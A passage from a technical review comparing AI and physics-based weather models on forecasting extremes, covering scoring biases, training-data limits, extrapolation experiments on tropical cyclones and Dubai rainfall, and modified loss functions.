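Both studies looked for the strongest wind near the centre of the forecast storm, wherever the model had placed the storm. A sharp storm in the wrong place therefore counts as a position error, not as a weak storm, so these studies are fairly direct evidence of smoothing. In *TCBench*, Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues (2026) use a public benchmark and similarly find that AI models need post-processing or task-specific training to forecast realistic intensities. The ranking among AI models is less settled. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for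 hurricane forecasts* describes tests in which Aurora came closer than Pangu-Weather to the intensities of tropical cyclones in ERA5, but Dacre and colleagues found that Aurora's midlatitude storms were weaker than Pangu-Weather's.

### Records at fixed places

Zhang and colleagues scored temperature and wind at fixed places rather than following storms. They compared HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on the heat, cold and wind records of 2020 described earlier, which cover land outside Antarctica.

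Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models had a lower RMSE for wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and narrowed beyond day five.

To avoid counting the same heatwave day after day, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the largest exceedance per month in each cell. They also repeated it for 2018, for separate seasons and climate zones, and with a 31-day moving window in place of calendar months. HRES stayed ahead in every test, including when they evaluated the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0.

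The AI models mostly underestimated how extreme the records were, forecasting temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES had a roughly constant error for cold records and tended to understate heat and wind only slightly. The AI models also forecast too few records.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate. They think the AI models interpolate between past weather patterns and behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in HRES impose no such cap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training on squared error also smooths out sharp peaks, but they expect probabilistic AI models to have trouble with records too, because those models learn from the same archive. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based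 models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the team is now testing this.

Outside researchers mostly accepted the result but questioned how far it applies. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University describes the three AI models as an older generation, and Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University points out that the study leaves out extreme rainfall. Zhang and colleagues themselves discuss a statistical difficulty with their main test, which uses only cases in which a record occurred.

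### Choosing cases by their outcome

Scoring forecasts only on cases that turned out extreme is known as outcome selection, and it can make good forecasts look biased. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives an example from a supermarket. Every product has a positive expected number of sales per day, but on any given day some products sell nothing, so the forecasts for those products were too high. Scoring only those products makes even the best possible forecasts look biased upward. Scoring only that day's best-sellers usually makes the forecasts look too low.

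The size of the effect is easy to derive. Measure each outcome $Y$ as a departure from normal, in standard deviations, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Let $m$ be the conditional mean and $\rho$ its correlation with $Y$. As in the earlier example, the variance of $m$ is $\rho^2$. The covariance of $m$ and $Y$ is also $\rho^2$, because the remainder $Y - m$ is uncorrelated with $m$. If both are normally distributed, the average forecast among cases with outcome $y$ lies on a straight line:

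$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid Y=y] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(m,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}\,y = \rho^2 y.$$

The average shortfall is therefore $(1-\rho^2)\,y$, which grows linearly with the outcome. If the old record was $r$ and the new value beats it by $d$, the shortfall is $(1-\rho^2)(r+d)$. With a correlation of 0.8, each extra degree of margin adds 0.36 degrees to the average shortfall. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, and here it arises even though the forecasts are not capped and have no trouble extrapolating.

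It is tempting to conclude that HRES won because it does not forecast a mean. To test this idea, imagine a forecaster with exactly the same information who issues a random draw $D$ from the correct distribution of outcomes. This is an idealised version of a single physics-based run. Given the information, the draw averages $m$, and chance in the draw is unrelated to chance in the weather. So among cases with outcome $y$,

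$$\mathbb{E}[D \mid Y=y] = \mathbb{E}[m \mid Y=y],$$

$$\mathbb{E}[(D-y)^2 \mid Y=y] = \mathbb{E}[(m-y)^2 \mid Y=y] + \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{information}) \mid Y=y].$$

The draw has the same average shortfall as the mean forecast, and a larger squared error. Neither equation needs a normal distribution.

The table gives the figures for a normal distribution and an outcome three standard deviations above normal.

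| Forecast | Mean squared error, all cases | Average shortfall at an outcome of 3 | Mean squared error at an outcome of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal mean, correlation 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.08 | 1.40 |
| Random draw, same information | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| Random draw, better information (0.83) | 0.62 | 0.93 | 1.40 |

The random draw has twice the squared error of the mean forecast over all cases, but only a quarter more when the outcome is 3. Scoring only extreme outcomes shrinks the draw's disadvantage without reversing it, and a small advantage in information is then enough to close the gap. The forecaster in the last row issues random draws, and its conditional mean has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome. It ties with the ideal mean forecast on the extreme cases but still does much worse overall. Slightly better information about records could therefore be enough for HRES to win on them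 while losing on average.

A forecaster can also score better on selected cases by exaggerating. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a problem in which the correlation is about 0.58. The ideal mean forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, while an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to that forecast had an error of 6.96. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was 1.61, against 2.12 for the ideal forecast. By the formula above, a random draw would have an error of about 2.8 there. Selecting the largest outcomes therefore rewards deliberately high forecasts, but realistic variability alone does not improve the score.

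Selecting cases by outcome can therefore explain the straight-line shortfall of the AI models but not, by itself, why HRES beat them. Two other results support this. Biegert and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Olivetti and Messori that also selected cases by outcome but used the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. The AI models did marginally better in that comparison. Selection should also matter least at short lead times, when little uncertainty is left to average over, yet HRES had its largest lead on records at those lead times.

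Wind has another explanation that doesn't involve extrapolation. GraphCast averages the two wind components separately, so its wind speeds are lower than even an ideal forecast of mean speed. A random draw would not have this defect, so it could beat GraphCast on wind records without better information. This argument does not apply to temperature, because temperature has no direction.

Zhang and colleagues also ran checks that did not select cases by outcome. One used only cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES again had the lower error, on a much smaller sample. This is some evidence in favor of HRES, because an ideal random draw would have a higher error than an ideal mean forecast on those cases too. But requiring both models to forecast a record excludes every false alarm that HRES raised alone.

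They also shifted each model's forecasts up or down in steps, counting at each step how many of the actual records the model predicted and how many of its forecast records came true. This test doesn't penalize a model that merely understates extremes, because one of the shifts will correct for that. HRES still did better than all three AI models at every lead time. This suggests that its forecasts contained better information about where and when records would occur, though later work by some of the same researchers casts doubt on that conclusion.

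### One set of forecasts under several scores

Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang and Lerch, tested how much the verdict depends on the score. They used forecasts for 2022 from HRES and the operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora, at lead times from one to ten days. They kept the same definition of a record but checked all four models against the analysis fields that the forecasts had started from.

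They first counted the records each model forecast over land. The miss rate is the share of actual records the model did not forecast. The false alarm ratio is the share of forecast records that did not occur. The frequency bias is the number of records forecast divided by the number that occurred.

| Record | Model | Miss rate | False alarm ratio | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
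| | GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| | Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Cold | HRES | 49% | 46% | 0.95 |
| | GraphCast | 70% | 37% | 0.48 |
| | Aurora | 65% | 22% | 0.45 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 94% | 43% | 0.10 |
| Wind | HRES | 62% | 62% | 0.99 |
| | GraphCast | 91% | 68% | 0.27 |
| | Aurora | 90% | 36% | 0.15 |
| | Pangu-Weather | 96% | 76% | 0.18 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, with 53 correct and 99 false alarms. GraphCast forecast 60, with 30 correct and 30 false alarms. HRES therefore caught 23 more records than GraphCast but raised 69 more false alarms. At least 69 of HRES's false alarms must have come when GraphCast forecast no record. Zhang and colleagues' check on jointly forecast records would exclude such cases.

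All the AI models forecast too few records, as one would expect of forecasts that resemble a mean or a median. When such a forecast does exceed the record and the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, a record is more likely than not, so fewer than half of these forecasts should be false alarms. Aurora fits this pattern for heat, cold and wind. For wind, most of the record forecasts from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were wrong, which averaging alone does not explain.

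Biegert and colleagues then scored the same forecasts with two versions of squared error that concentrate on extremes. The outcome-weighted error is ordinary squared error averaged over the cases in which a record occurred, which is what Zhang and colleagues used. The threshold-weighted error covers all cases but counts only the part of the error that concerns values beyond the record. For a heat record $t$, a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$, it is

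- $(x-y)^2$ if both exceed the record;
- $(y-t)^2$ for a miss;
- $(x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y)$ for a false alarm;
- zero if neither exceeds the record.

Here is how the two treat some forecasts when the record is 40 °C.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Outcome-weighted | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 °C | 43 °C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 38 °C | 42 °C | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 30 °C | 42 °C | 144 | 144 | 4 |
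| 42 °C | 38 °C | 16 | not counted | 12 |

Under the outcome-weighted error, HRES generally came first for all three kinds of record, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. HRES raised many false alarms, which this score doesn't penalize. The river in the earlier example illustrates this weakness. It has a 5% chance of reaching 8 m, but a forecaster judged only on flood days would do best by forecasting 8 m every day.

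For heat over land, HRES probably benefited from this weakness, because it forecast records 1.5 times as often as they occurred. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.8, raising every random draw by 0.13 standard deviations makes values beyond 3 about 1.5 times as common. The squared error at an outcome of 3 then falls from 1.76 to 1.49, three quarters of the way to the error of the ideal mean forecast. The global results support this explanation. When Biegert and colleagues added the oceans and Antarctica, HRES forecast heat records only 0.36 times as often as they occurred, and Aurora had the lower outcome-weighted error at every lead time.

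HRES forecast cold and wind records about as often as they occurred, so exaggeration does not explain its lead on them. A slight advantage in information would be enough to explain it, and for wind, averaging the components adds to the AI models' shortfall. The choice of data may also help HRES. Zhang and colleagues counted 338,235 wind records for 2020 in HRES-fc0, against 53,345 in ERA5, possibly because HRES has a finer grid. Many of the apparent wind records in HRES-fc0 may therefore reflect the grid more than unusual weather.

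The threshold-weighted error gave nearly the opposite ranking. Aurora generally had the lowest error for all three kinds of record, and at longer lead times HRES did considerably worse than every AI model. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of the total for HRES, while misses made up more than half of the total for Aurora and Pangu-Weather.

This score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as the mirror-image miss. In the table, a forecast of 38 °C before a day of 42 °C gets a penalty of 4, and the reverse gets 12. Every miss of a given record value gets the same penalty, whether the forecast was 38 °C or 30 °C. Both features arise because the conditional mean is still a best possible forecast under this score. If a day has a 30% chance of reaching 42 °C and will otherwise reach 38 °C, the mean is 39.2 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected score stays at or below the record, so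 it gives no warning to someone who would want one at a 30% chance.

Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold-weighted error therefore favours models trained on squared error. They caution that the three-to-one penalty comes from the formula and does not reflect how much harm misses and false alarms do in practice. In many warning systems, a miss is the more harmful mistake.

### What remains after recalibration

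Because these rankings depend so much on the penalty for false alarms, they don't settle which model has the best information about coming extremes. If a model's forecasts of 35 °C at some place are usually followed by days of 37 °C, they are biased, but they are just as useful to someone who knows to read 35 as 37. To compare models with such biases corrected, Biegert and colleagues recalibrated each model separately for every place and lead time. Their method replaces each forecast value with a distribution based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, and requires higher forecasts to give distributions shifted towards higher outcomes. They then scored the part of these distributions beyond the record with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution with the outcome.

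After recalibration, HRES no longer led consistently. Aurora and GraphCast did better on cold records at medium and long lead times, and Aurora did best on heat records at day ten. For wind records, the differences between models shrank as lead time grew. Pangu-Weather was generally the weakest. Biegert and colleagues also split the threshold-weighted error into an information part and a miscalibration part. The information part was similar across the models, though Pangu-Weather was again somewhat worse. Most of the difference between HRES and the AI models was in the miscalibration part.

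That miscalibration is not necessarily a fault in HRES. The calculation counts a forecast as calibrated if the outcomes that follow it average the forecast value. This is the right standard for a mean, but an ideal random draw fails it. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, the outcomes that follow a draw of 3 average only 1.92. A physics-based model that simulated the atmosphere perfectly from slightly uncertain starting conditions would therefore look badly miscalibrated, and increasingly so at longer lead times.

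*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same approach to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES, and found that the AI models, especially GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that HRES did better at every shift they tried when they moved the forecasts up and down. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues applied a common shift, scaled to each place's variability, whereas recalibration can correct a different error at each place and forecast value. If the AI models understate extremes more in some regions than in others, a common shift would leave much of that error in place.

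Recalibration has weaknesses of its own. Scoring a recalibrated forecast measures how informative it could be after correction, but people who use the raw output do not get that correction. Biegert and colleagues also fitted the corrections to the same 708 start times that they scored. Records are rare at any one place, so each correction was based on few extreme cases. And recalibration cannot recover a distinction that the forecast has lost. If a model forecasts 2.3 m both for the river that might flood and for the one that is sure to stay at 2.3 m, recalibration gives both the same distribution.

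There may be no fully satisfactory way to score single-value forecasts of extremes. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to adapt the usual methods without encouraging forecasters to exaggerate, and Biegert and colleagues still list the problem as open. Probabilistic forecasts are easier to judge fairly. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, and it can put extra weight on extreme values and remain proper.

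## Separating the loss function from limited data and extrapolation

A model can understate extremes because of its loss function, because its training data record extremes as weaker than they were, because those data contain too few extreme cases, or because it fails outside the range of conditions it has learned from. Most published model comparisons change several of these factors at once, but the factors have different effects, and a few experiments use those differences to tell them apart.

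### Four causes of a weak forecast

The loss weakens a forecast only when the outcome is uncertain, because when only one outcome is possible, the average equals that outcome. Training data that understate extremes can weaken a forecast even without uncertainty. If the archive lists 45 m/s for a storm whose winds reached 70 m/s, a model that learned the archive perfectly would forecast 45 m/s. With too few extreme examples, the network does not learn to recognise the starting conditions that lead to extremes, and its forecasts stay close to ordinary weather. A model may also have plenty of examples up to some strength but misjudge anything stronger because it fails to extrapolate.

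| Cause | Expected pattern | What should remove the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Grows with uncertainty, and so usually with lead time; affects ordinary storms as well as records | Training the same network on the same data to forecast a distribution |
| Weak training data | Present from the first hours; visible against observations but not against the training archive | Data with realistic extremes |
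| Too few examples | Worse for new extremes than for equally strong ones in the training data | More examples of the same strength |
| Failure to extrapolate | Sets in at the edge of the training range, even a day ahead | Examples from beyond the edge |

The causes can reinforce each other. Having few examples makes it harder for a model to predict which days will turn extreme, and squared-error training favors milder forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Scarcity and failure to extrapolate also overlap, since an unprecedented event is one with no examples in the training data.

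### Weak winds in ERA5

The strongest winds of a tropical cyclone blow in a ring around the eye that may be only a few tens of kilometres across. The physics-based model behind ERA5 has grid points about 31 km apart, which is too coarse to represent that ring properly.

Some figures in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) give an idea of the gap between real storms and ERA5. The original Saffir–Simpson hurricane scale paired category 3 with central pressures of 945 to 964 hPa and category 5 with less than 920 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). In ERA5, the median pressure of category 3 storms is 987 hPa. Sun and colleagues counted a storm as category 5 in their tests if its ERA5 pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Even that is a strict test, because the average real category 5 storm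 does not get that low in ERA5.

A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would therefore make tropical cyclones too weak, whatever its loss function. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports a sign of this in a study of 178 tropical cyclones. Operational AI ensemble models, which are not trained to predict the mean, still produced a distribution of storm intensities similar to ERA5's, even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0.

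Better data seem to help a great deal. Alet and colleagues trained their cyclone model on a dedicated database of past cyclones as well as on atmospheric analyses. It forecast intensity better than HAFS, a specialised American hurricane model with a far finer grid, even though its input was coarser than that of global models. Coarse weather maps evidently contain enough information to forecast strong storms when the training data show those storms at their true strength. But the model is also probabilistic, so the database may not fully explain its accuracy.

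Weak data also affect scoring. According to Messori and colleagues, conclusions about cyclone intensity can reverse depending on whether researchers check forecasts against ERA5 or against best-track data, the estimates of position and strength that forecasters compile after each storm. But weak data cannot explain a shortfall that appears when researchers both train and check a model on ERA5, as they did for much of the evidence on record-breaking events and in an experiment where Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from a model's training data.

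### Training without strong cyclones

Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, the early Nvidia model, because newer ones cost much more to train. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 archive for 1979 to 2015:

- the full archive;
- an archive without the times when pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed roughly all category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data;
- an archive of the same reduced size that kept those storms and lost other times at random;
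- an archive without such storms in the western Pacific;
- an archive without such storms in the North Atlantic.

Five networks were trained on each version, with the same architecture and settings but different random starting weights. The networks then forecast the 20 storms of 2018 to 2023 that reached category 5 in ERA5, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

The networks trained on the full or randomly reduced archive forecast the storms' development fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without any strong tropical cyclones did much worse. When their forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the predicted storm strengthened for about a day, then almost stopped, and barely got below 980 hPa. When they began a day after, with the storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training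 data, the predicted storm weakened. Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all forecasts from the full-archive networks, but stayed above 980 hPa for five days in every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, which would have led anyone relying on them to prepare for a moderate category 3 storm.

The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global and tropical weather, storm tracks, and category 1 and 2 storms, so the problem did not show up in ordinary scores.

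The architecture and loss never changed, so the difference must come from the data, and the random removal shows that the archive's smaller size did not cause it. The archive without strong tropical cyclones still held many midlatitude storms below 988 hPa, so the networks had not simply learned a minimum pressure. Midlatitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, and what the networks learned from the first kind of storm did not carry over to the second.

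Tropical storms in other oceans did help. The networks trained without strong storms in the western Pacific, or without those in the North Atlantic, forecast intensification for every test storm in the missing basin, and many forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as those trained on the full archive. They did worse on the other ten, possibly because excluding those storms removed about half of the strong storms in the archive.

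Messori and colleagues describe a similar 2019 result on a much smaller problem. A neural network reproduced Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, almost perfectly, but performed very badly in any region of the system's behaviour that the researchers had removed from its training data.

The FourCastNet result is good evidence that the networks failed to extrapolate across a wide gap, from category 2 storms to category 5. A forecast of a record temperature, however, may have to exceed the old record by only half a degree. The experiment also does not show why the networks trained on the full archive made the storms too weak. Their training data included storms of that strength, so failure to extrapolate is not the obvious explanation. The scarcity of such storms, the loss function and the difficulty neural networks have with fine detail could all contribute.

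### Dubai's rainfall and learning from other regions

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai with a peak of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The previous maximum there in the ERA5 archive was 33 mm. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) estimate that such rain occurs about once in 150 years, though with a very wide margin of error. Yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast still forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead.

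A model could do this by extrapolating from weaker storms around Dubai or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. Translocation was possible, since the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast also uses the same learned weights all over the globe, which gives it a way to transfer what it learns from one region to another.

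To test this, Sun and colleagues capped the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours, left the Dubai data unchanged, and trained GraphCast a little longer on the modified data. Its five-day forecast for the Dubai storm dropped to just over 30 mm. The forecast winds and pressure patterns remained good, as did the model's global accuracy. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai therefore depends on the training data from storms in other places.

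This is convincing evidence of translocation but a poor test of extrapolation. The capped data still included the conditions for heavy rain but paired them with 30 mm, so even a model that could extrapolate well would have learned to forecast about 30 mm. Removing those storms, as in the FourCastNet experiment, would have been a fairer test, but it would have meant training GraphCast from scratch. Sun and colleagues say that their results do not rule out some extrapolation.

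FuXi forecast 44 mm for the same storm one day ahead, but only about 25 mm five days ahead, which was below the old local maximum. Because the training range was the same in both cases, Sun and colleagues put the five-day shortfall down largely to smoothing rather than to an inability to exceed that range. They attribute the smoothing to both the loss and the way neural networks learn fine detail, and suspect that tuning FuXi for long lead times made it worse.

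GraphCast also underpredicts heavy rain within its training range. For the five heaviest comparable rainstorms of 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. The training data included heavier cases, so failure to extrapolate cannot be the reason. Scarce training examples and smoothing from the squared-error loss could both be reasons, and choosing storms because they turned out heavy probably adds to the shortfall.

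In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth presented the work as good news under the headline *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The headline is fair for Dubai, where the rain was unprecedented only locally, but it would be too optimistic for a storm stronger than any of its kind in the global archive.

The distinction also matters for temperature and wind records, because most studies define them locally. A record for one grid cell in January may be unremarkable a few hundred kilometres away. Developers often scale each variable by its global average and spread, as Sun and colleagues point out in their cyclone study, so a local record can have the same scaled value as an ordinary reading elsewhere. Many of the records used to test extrapolation may therefore not require it.

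### The records of 2020 checked against different data

Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own starting fields and the ERA5-trained models against ERA5. *Beyond the record* revisits their test for 2020, on a coarser grid and with ERA5 records from 1979 to 2019. It separates the choice of dataset for identifying records from the choice of dataset for measuring error. The table gives RMSE two days ahead, using ERA5 throughout to identify the record cases.

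| Cases | Error measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures (°C) | ERA5 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| | HRES-fc0 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| Heat records (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold records (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
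| Wind records (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For temperature, the AI models beat HRES when scored against ERA5 but lose to it when the same forecasts and selected cases are scored against HRES-fc0. This reversal occurs over all cases as well as on records, so it reflects a general difference between the two datasets. They also differ on which records occurred. ERA5 shows 7,754 heat records in the sample and HRES-fc0 shows 4,102, but only 2,548 appear in both.

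The reversal is a good reason to distrust any temperature ranking based on a single dataset, but it doesn't overturn Zhang and colleagues' result. When each model is scored against its own dataset, on the heat records in that dataset, HRES has an error of 1.16 °C and the AI models have errors of 1.42 to 1.48 °C. Over all temperatures, HRES and GraphCast are almost level when scored the same way, at 0.96 and 0.98 °C. The re-examination also used only AI models that start from ERA5, so it doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' tests of the operational versions.

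For wind, HRES has the lowest error on observed records whichever dataset the forecasts are scored against. But when HRES and GraphCast both forecast a wind record, GraphCast has the lower error against ERA5 (0.90 m/s, compared with 1.11 m/s for HRES), and the two are nearly equal against HRES-fc0. A conditional mean would produce this pattern, because it is too low on average only when cases are selected by their outcome. A model that could not handle record winds should do badly in both sets of cases. However, the comparison covers only 824 cases and excludes every record that GraphCast failed to forecast.

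The number of records each model forecast also points to smoothing. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records at two days ahead, 795 at five days and 38 at ten days. For cold records, the numbers were 694, 705 and 19. HRES forecast between 4,400 and 4,700 wind records at all three lead times. A fixed limit at the edge of the training data would not cause FuXi's drop between day five and day ten, but its second network takes over in that interval. Pangu-Weather, which learned only single steps, forecast slightly more wind records at ten days than at two.

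### How strong is the case for a structural limit?

The strongest evidence for a structural limit on forecasting records is that HRES beat the AI models by a large margin in the first few days, when averaging should matter least. Messori and colleagues cite a similar finding for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which broke national records by several degrees. HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather at short lead times, though not in ordinary summers. The loss does not easily explain this, but scarce data or a failure to extrapolate might.

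AI ensembles trained on much the same archive have outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on events beyond local records, which would be surprising if the archive prevented models from forecasting such events well. But those ensembles differ from GraphCast in more than their loss, and *Beyond the record* does not claim to isolate the cause. Nearly all tests on record-breaking events have used deterministic models, so they cannot separate the effect of the loss from a failure to extrapolate.

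The loss and the scoring probably account for most of the gap on ordinary local records, at least beyond the first few days of a forecast. For tropical cyclones far stronger than any in the training data, failure to extrapolate explains the gap better, although the direct evidence comes from one fairly old model. The gap on temperature records at short lead times is still unexplained.

### An experiment to separate the causes

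For a cleaner test, researchers would train one architecture with squared error and with the CRPS, each once on the full archive and once on the archive without strong storms. They would then test all four versions on the same storms.

If the loss is the main problem, the CRPS version trained on the full archive should produce full-strength storms about as often as they occur. The average of its members should be roughly as weak as the squared-error forecast, because both would estimate the same conditional mean. If the main problem is a failure to extrapolate, both versions trained without strong storms should produce forecasts that level off near the strongest storms in their training data, and hardly any ensemble member should exceed that limit. Putting the strong storms back a few at a time would help to identify scarcity. A shortfall that shrinks steadily as more are added suggests scarcity,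 while one that largely disappears after the first few suggests extrapolation was the problem.

Weak data would still complicate a comparison with real storms. Researchers could avoid that by taking both the training data and the test storms from a long physics-based climate simulation. Sun and colleagues suggest such simulations for a related purpose, because they can supply hundreds of years of known weather, which ERA5 cannot. Computing time is a constraint but would not rule out the experiment for a model of FourCastNet's size. Each of their networks took about a week to train on four graphics processors, so training five networks for each of the four versions would take about 560 processor-days, compared with about 700 for the original experiment.

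An easier test may already be possible with U-Cast, one of the ensemble models in *Beyond the record*. Its developers first trained it as a deterministic model on absolute error, then briefly on the CRPS. The network could be tested on the same records before and after the second stage, and the two versions would differ mainly in their training objective and in how the model generates its ensemble members. This comparison would not test extrapolation to stronger storms, because both stages learn from the same archive.

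The outcome would affect which remedies are worth trying. Giving rare storms more weight in the loss can help a model learn from those in the archive, but Sun and colleagues warn that reweighting cannot help with storms the archive lacks. They consider it more promising to train on strong storms simulated with physics-based models in those cases, provided that researchers can fit the simulated storms into realistic global weather.

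## Modified losses and corrections for a single forecast

Developers who want to keep issuing a single forecast can make it more extreme by changing the loss, changing the mix of training cases, or correcting the forecast afterwards. Most of these methods also change the functional the forecast estimates, so users can no longer read it as an average of the possible outcomes.

### Keeping waves at full strength

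Under squared error, a model can reduce the penalty for a misplaced wave by weakening the wave. Subich and colleagues designed their modified loss to remove this incentive. They first split the squared error at each spatial scale into two terms. With forecast amplitude $a$, real amplitude $b$ and coherence $c$,

$$a^2+b^2-2abc=(a-b)^2+2ab(1-c).$$

The amplitude term, $(a-b)^2$, compares the strength of the waves wherever they lie. The coherence term, $2ab(1-c)$, penalizes waves in the wrong place. But it is also proportional to $a$, so a model that cannot place the waves can still shrink this term by forecasting weaker ones. Subich and colleagues replaced the product $ab$ with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$:

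$$(a-b)^2+2\max(a^2,b^2)(1-c).$$

Under the adjusted loss, making the forecast waves weaker than the real ones leaves the coherence term unchanged and increases the amplitude term. Suppose the real waves have an amplitude of 1 and the coherence is 0.5. Ordinary squared error gives half-strength waves a loss of 0.75 and full-strength waves a loss of 1, while the adjusted loss gives them 1.25 and 1. The adjusted loss is lowest at the real amplitude whatever the coherence, and it has no weights to tune.

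The resulting map has a realistic amount of variation, with features placed as accurately as the model can place them. In the earlier example with normal distributions and a correlation of 0.8, this means multiplying the conditional mean by 1.25. When the rescaled forecast is 3, the outcomes average 2.4, so a user who treats the forecast as an average will expect too high a value.

Subich and colleagues applied the loss to a released, already trained version of GraphCast. They first trained it on single six-hour steps, then extended the forecasts in stages to twelve steps. This took about 26 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), whereas training a model of similar size from scratch takes about a GPU-year.

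Subich and colleagues report that the effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but they used different criteria for the two figures. The first is based on the 25% loss of energy described earlier. The retrained model loses only a little energy at intermediate scales, but at long lead times it has more energy than the real weather at wavelengths below about 160 km, and they took that wavelength as its limit. In a version trained only on single steps, the excess began at about 450 km, and the forecasts matched the weather less well at every scale.

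Five days ahead, the retrained model placed Hurricane Ian about as accurately as the original GraphCast and, unlike the original, gave it a realistic strength. Results were similar for the tropical cyclones of summer 2022. These storms were already too weak in the HRES fields used for training, compared with observations, and the original GraphCast weakened them further as lead time grew. Retraining removed this additional weakening without changing the position errors. The weakness inherited from the HRES fields remained, as expected, because changing the loss does not make the storms in the training data stronger.

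Realistic variation could still be noise that has little to do with the weather. To check this, Subich and colleagues combined nine forecasts for the same time, started 12 hours apart, into a makeshift ensemble. Its CRPS was better than the original GraphCast's for most variables. However, a version they retrained with absolute error did about as well at five days for temperature and better for humidity and wind, so much of the gain may come from the extra training. The adjusted loss made short-range rainfall scores worse. Rain is patchy and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

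Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, tested the adjusted loss on a different model, built by the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. Used alone, the loss sharpened the forecasts but slightly raised their RMSE. They then added a penalty for errors in how quickly each field changes from place to place. They also had the model treat wind speed and direction separately, to address the low speeds that come from averaging each wind component on its own. With all three changes, the RMSE was very close to that of the version trained on squared error, and the fine detail was much better.

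### Penalizing forecasts that are too low

A developer can also make the penalty larger when the forecast falls short of an extreme. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for a global weather model in *ExtremeCast*. They argued that squared error fails on extremes because the highest values in a sample follow a skewed distribution. But the failure doesn't require skewness, because the conditional mean varies less than the outcomes even when everything is normally distributed.

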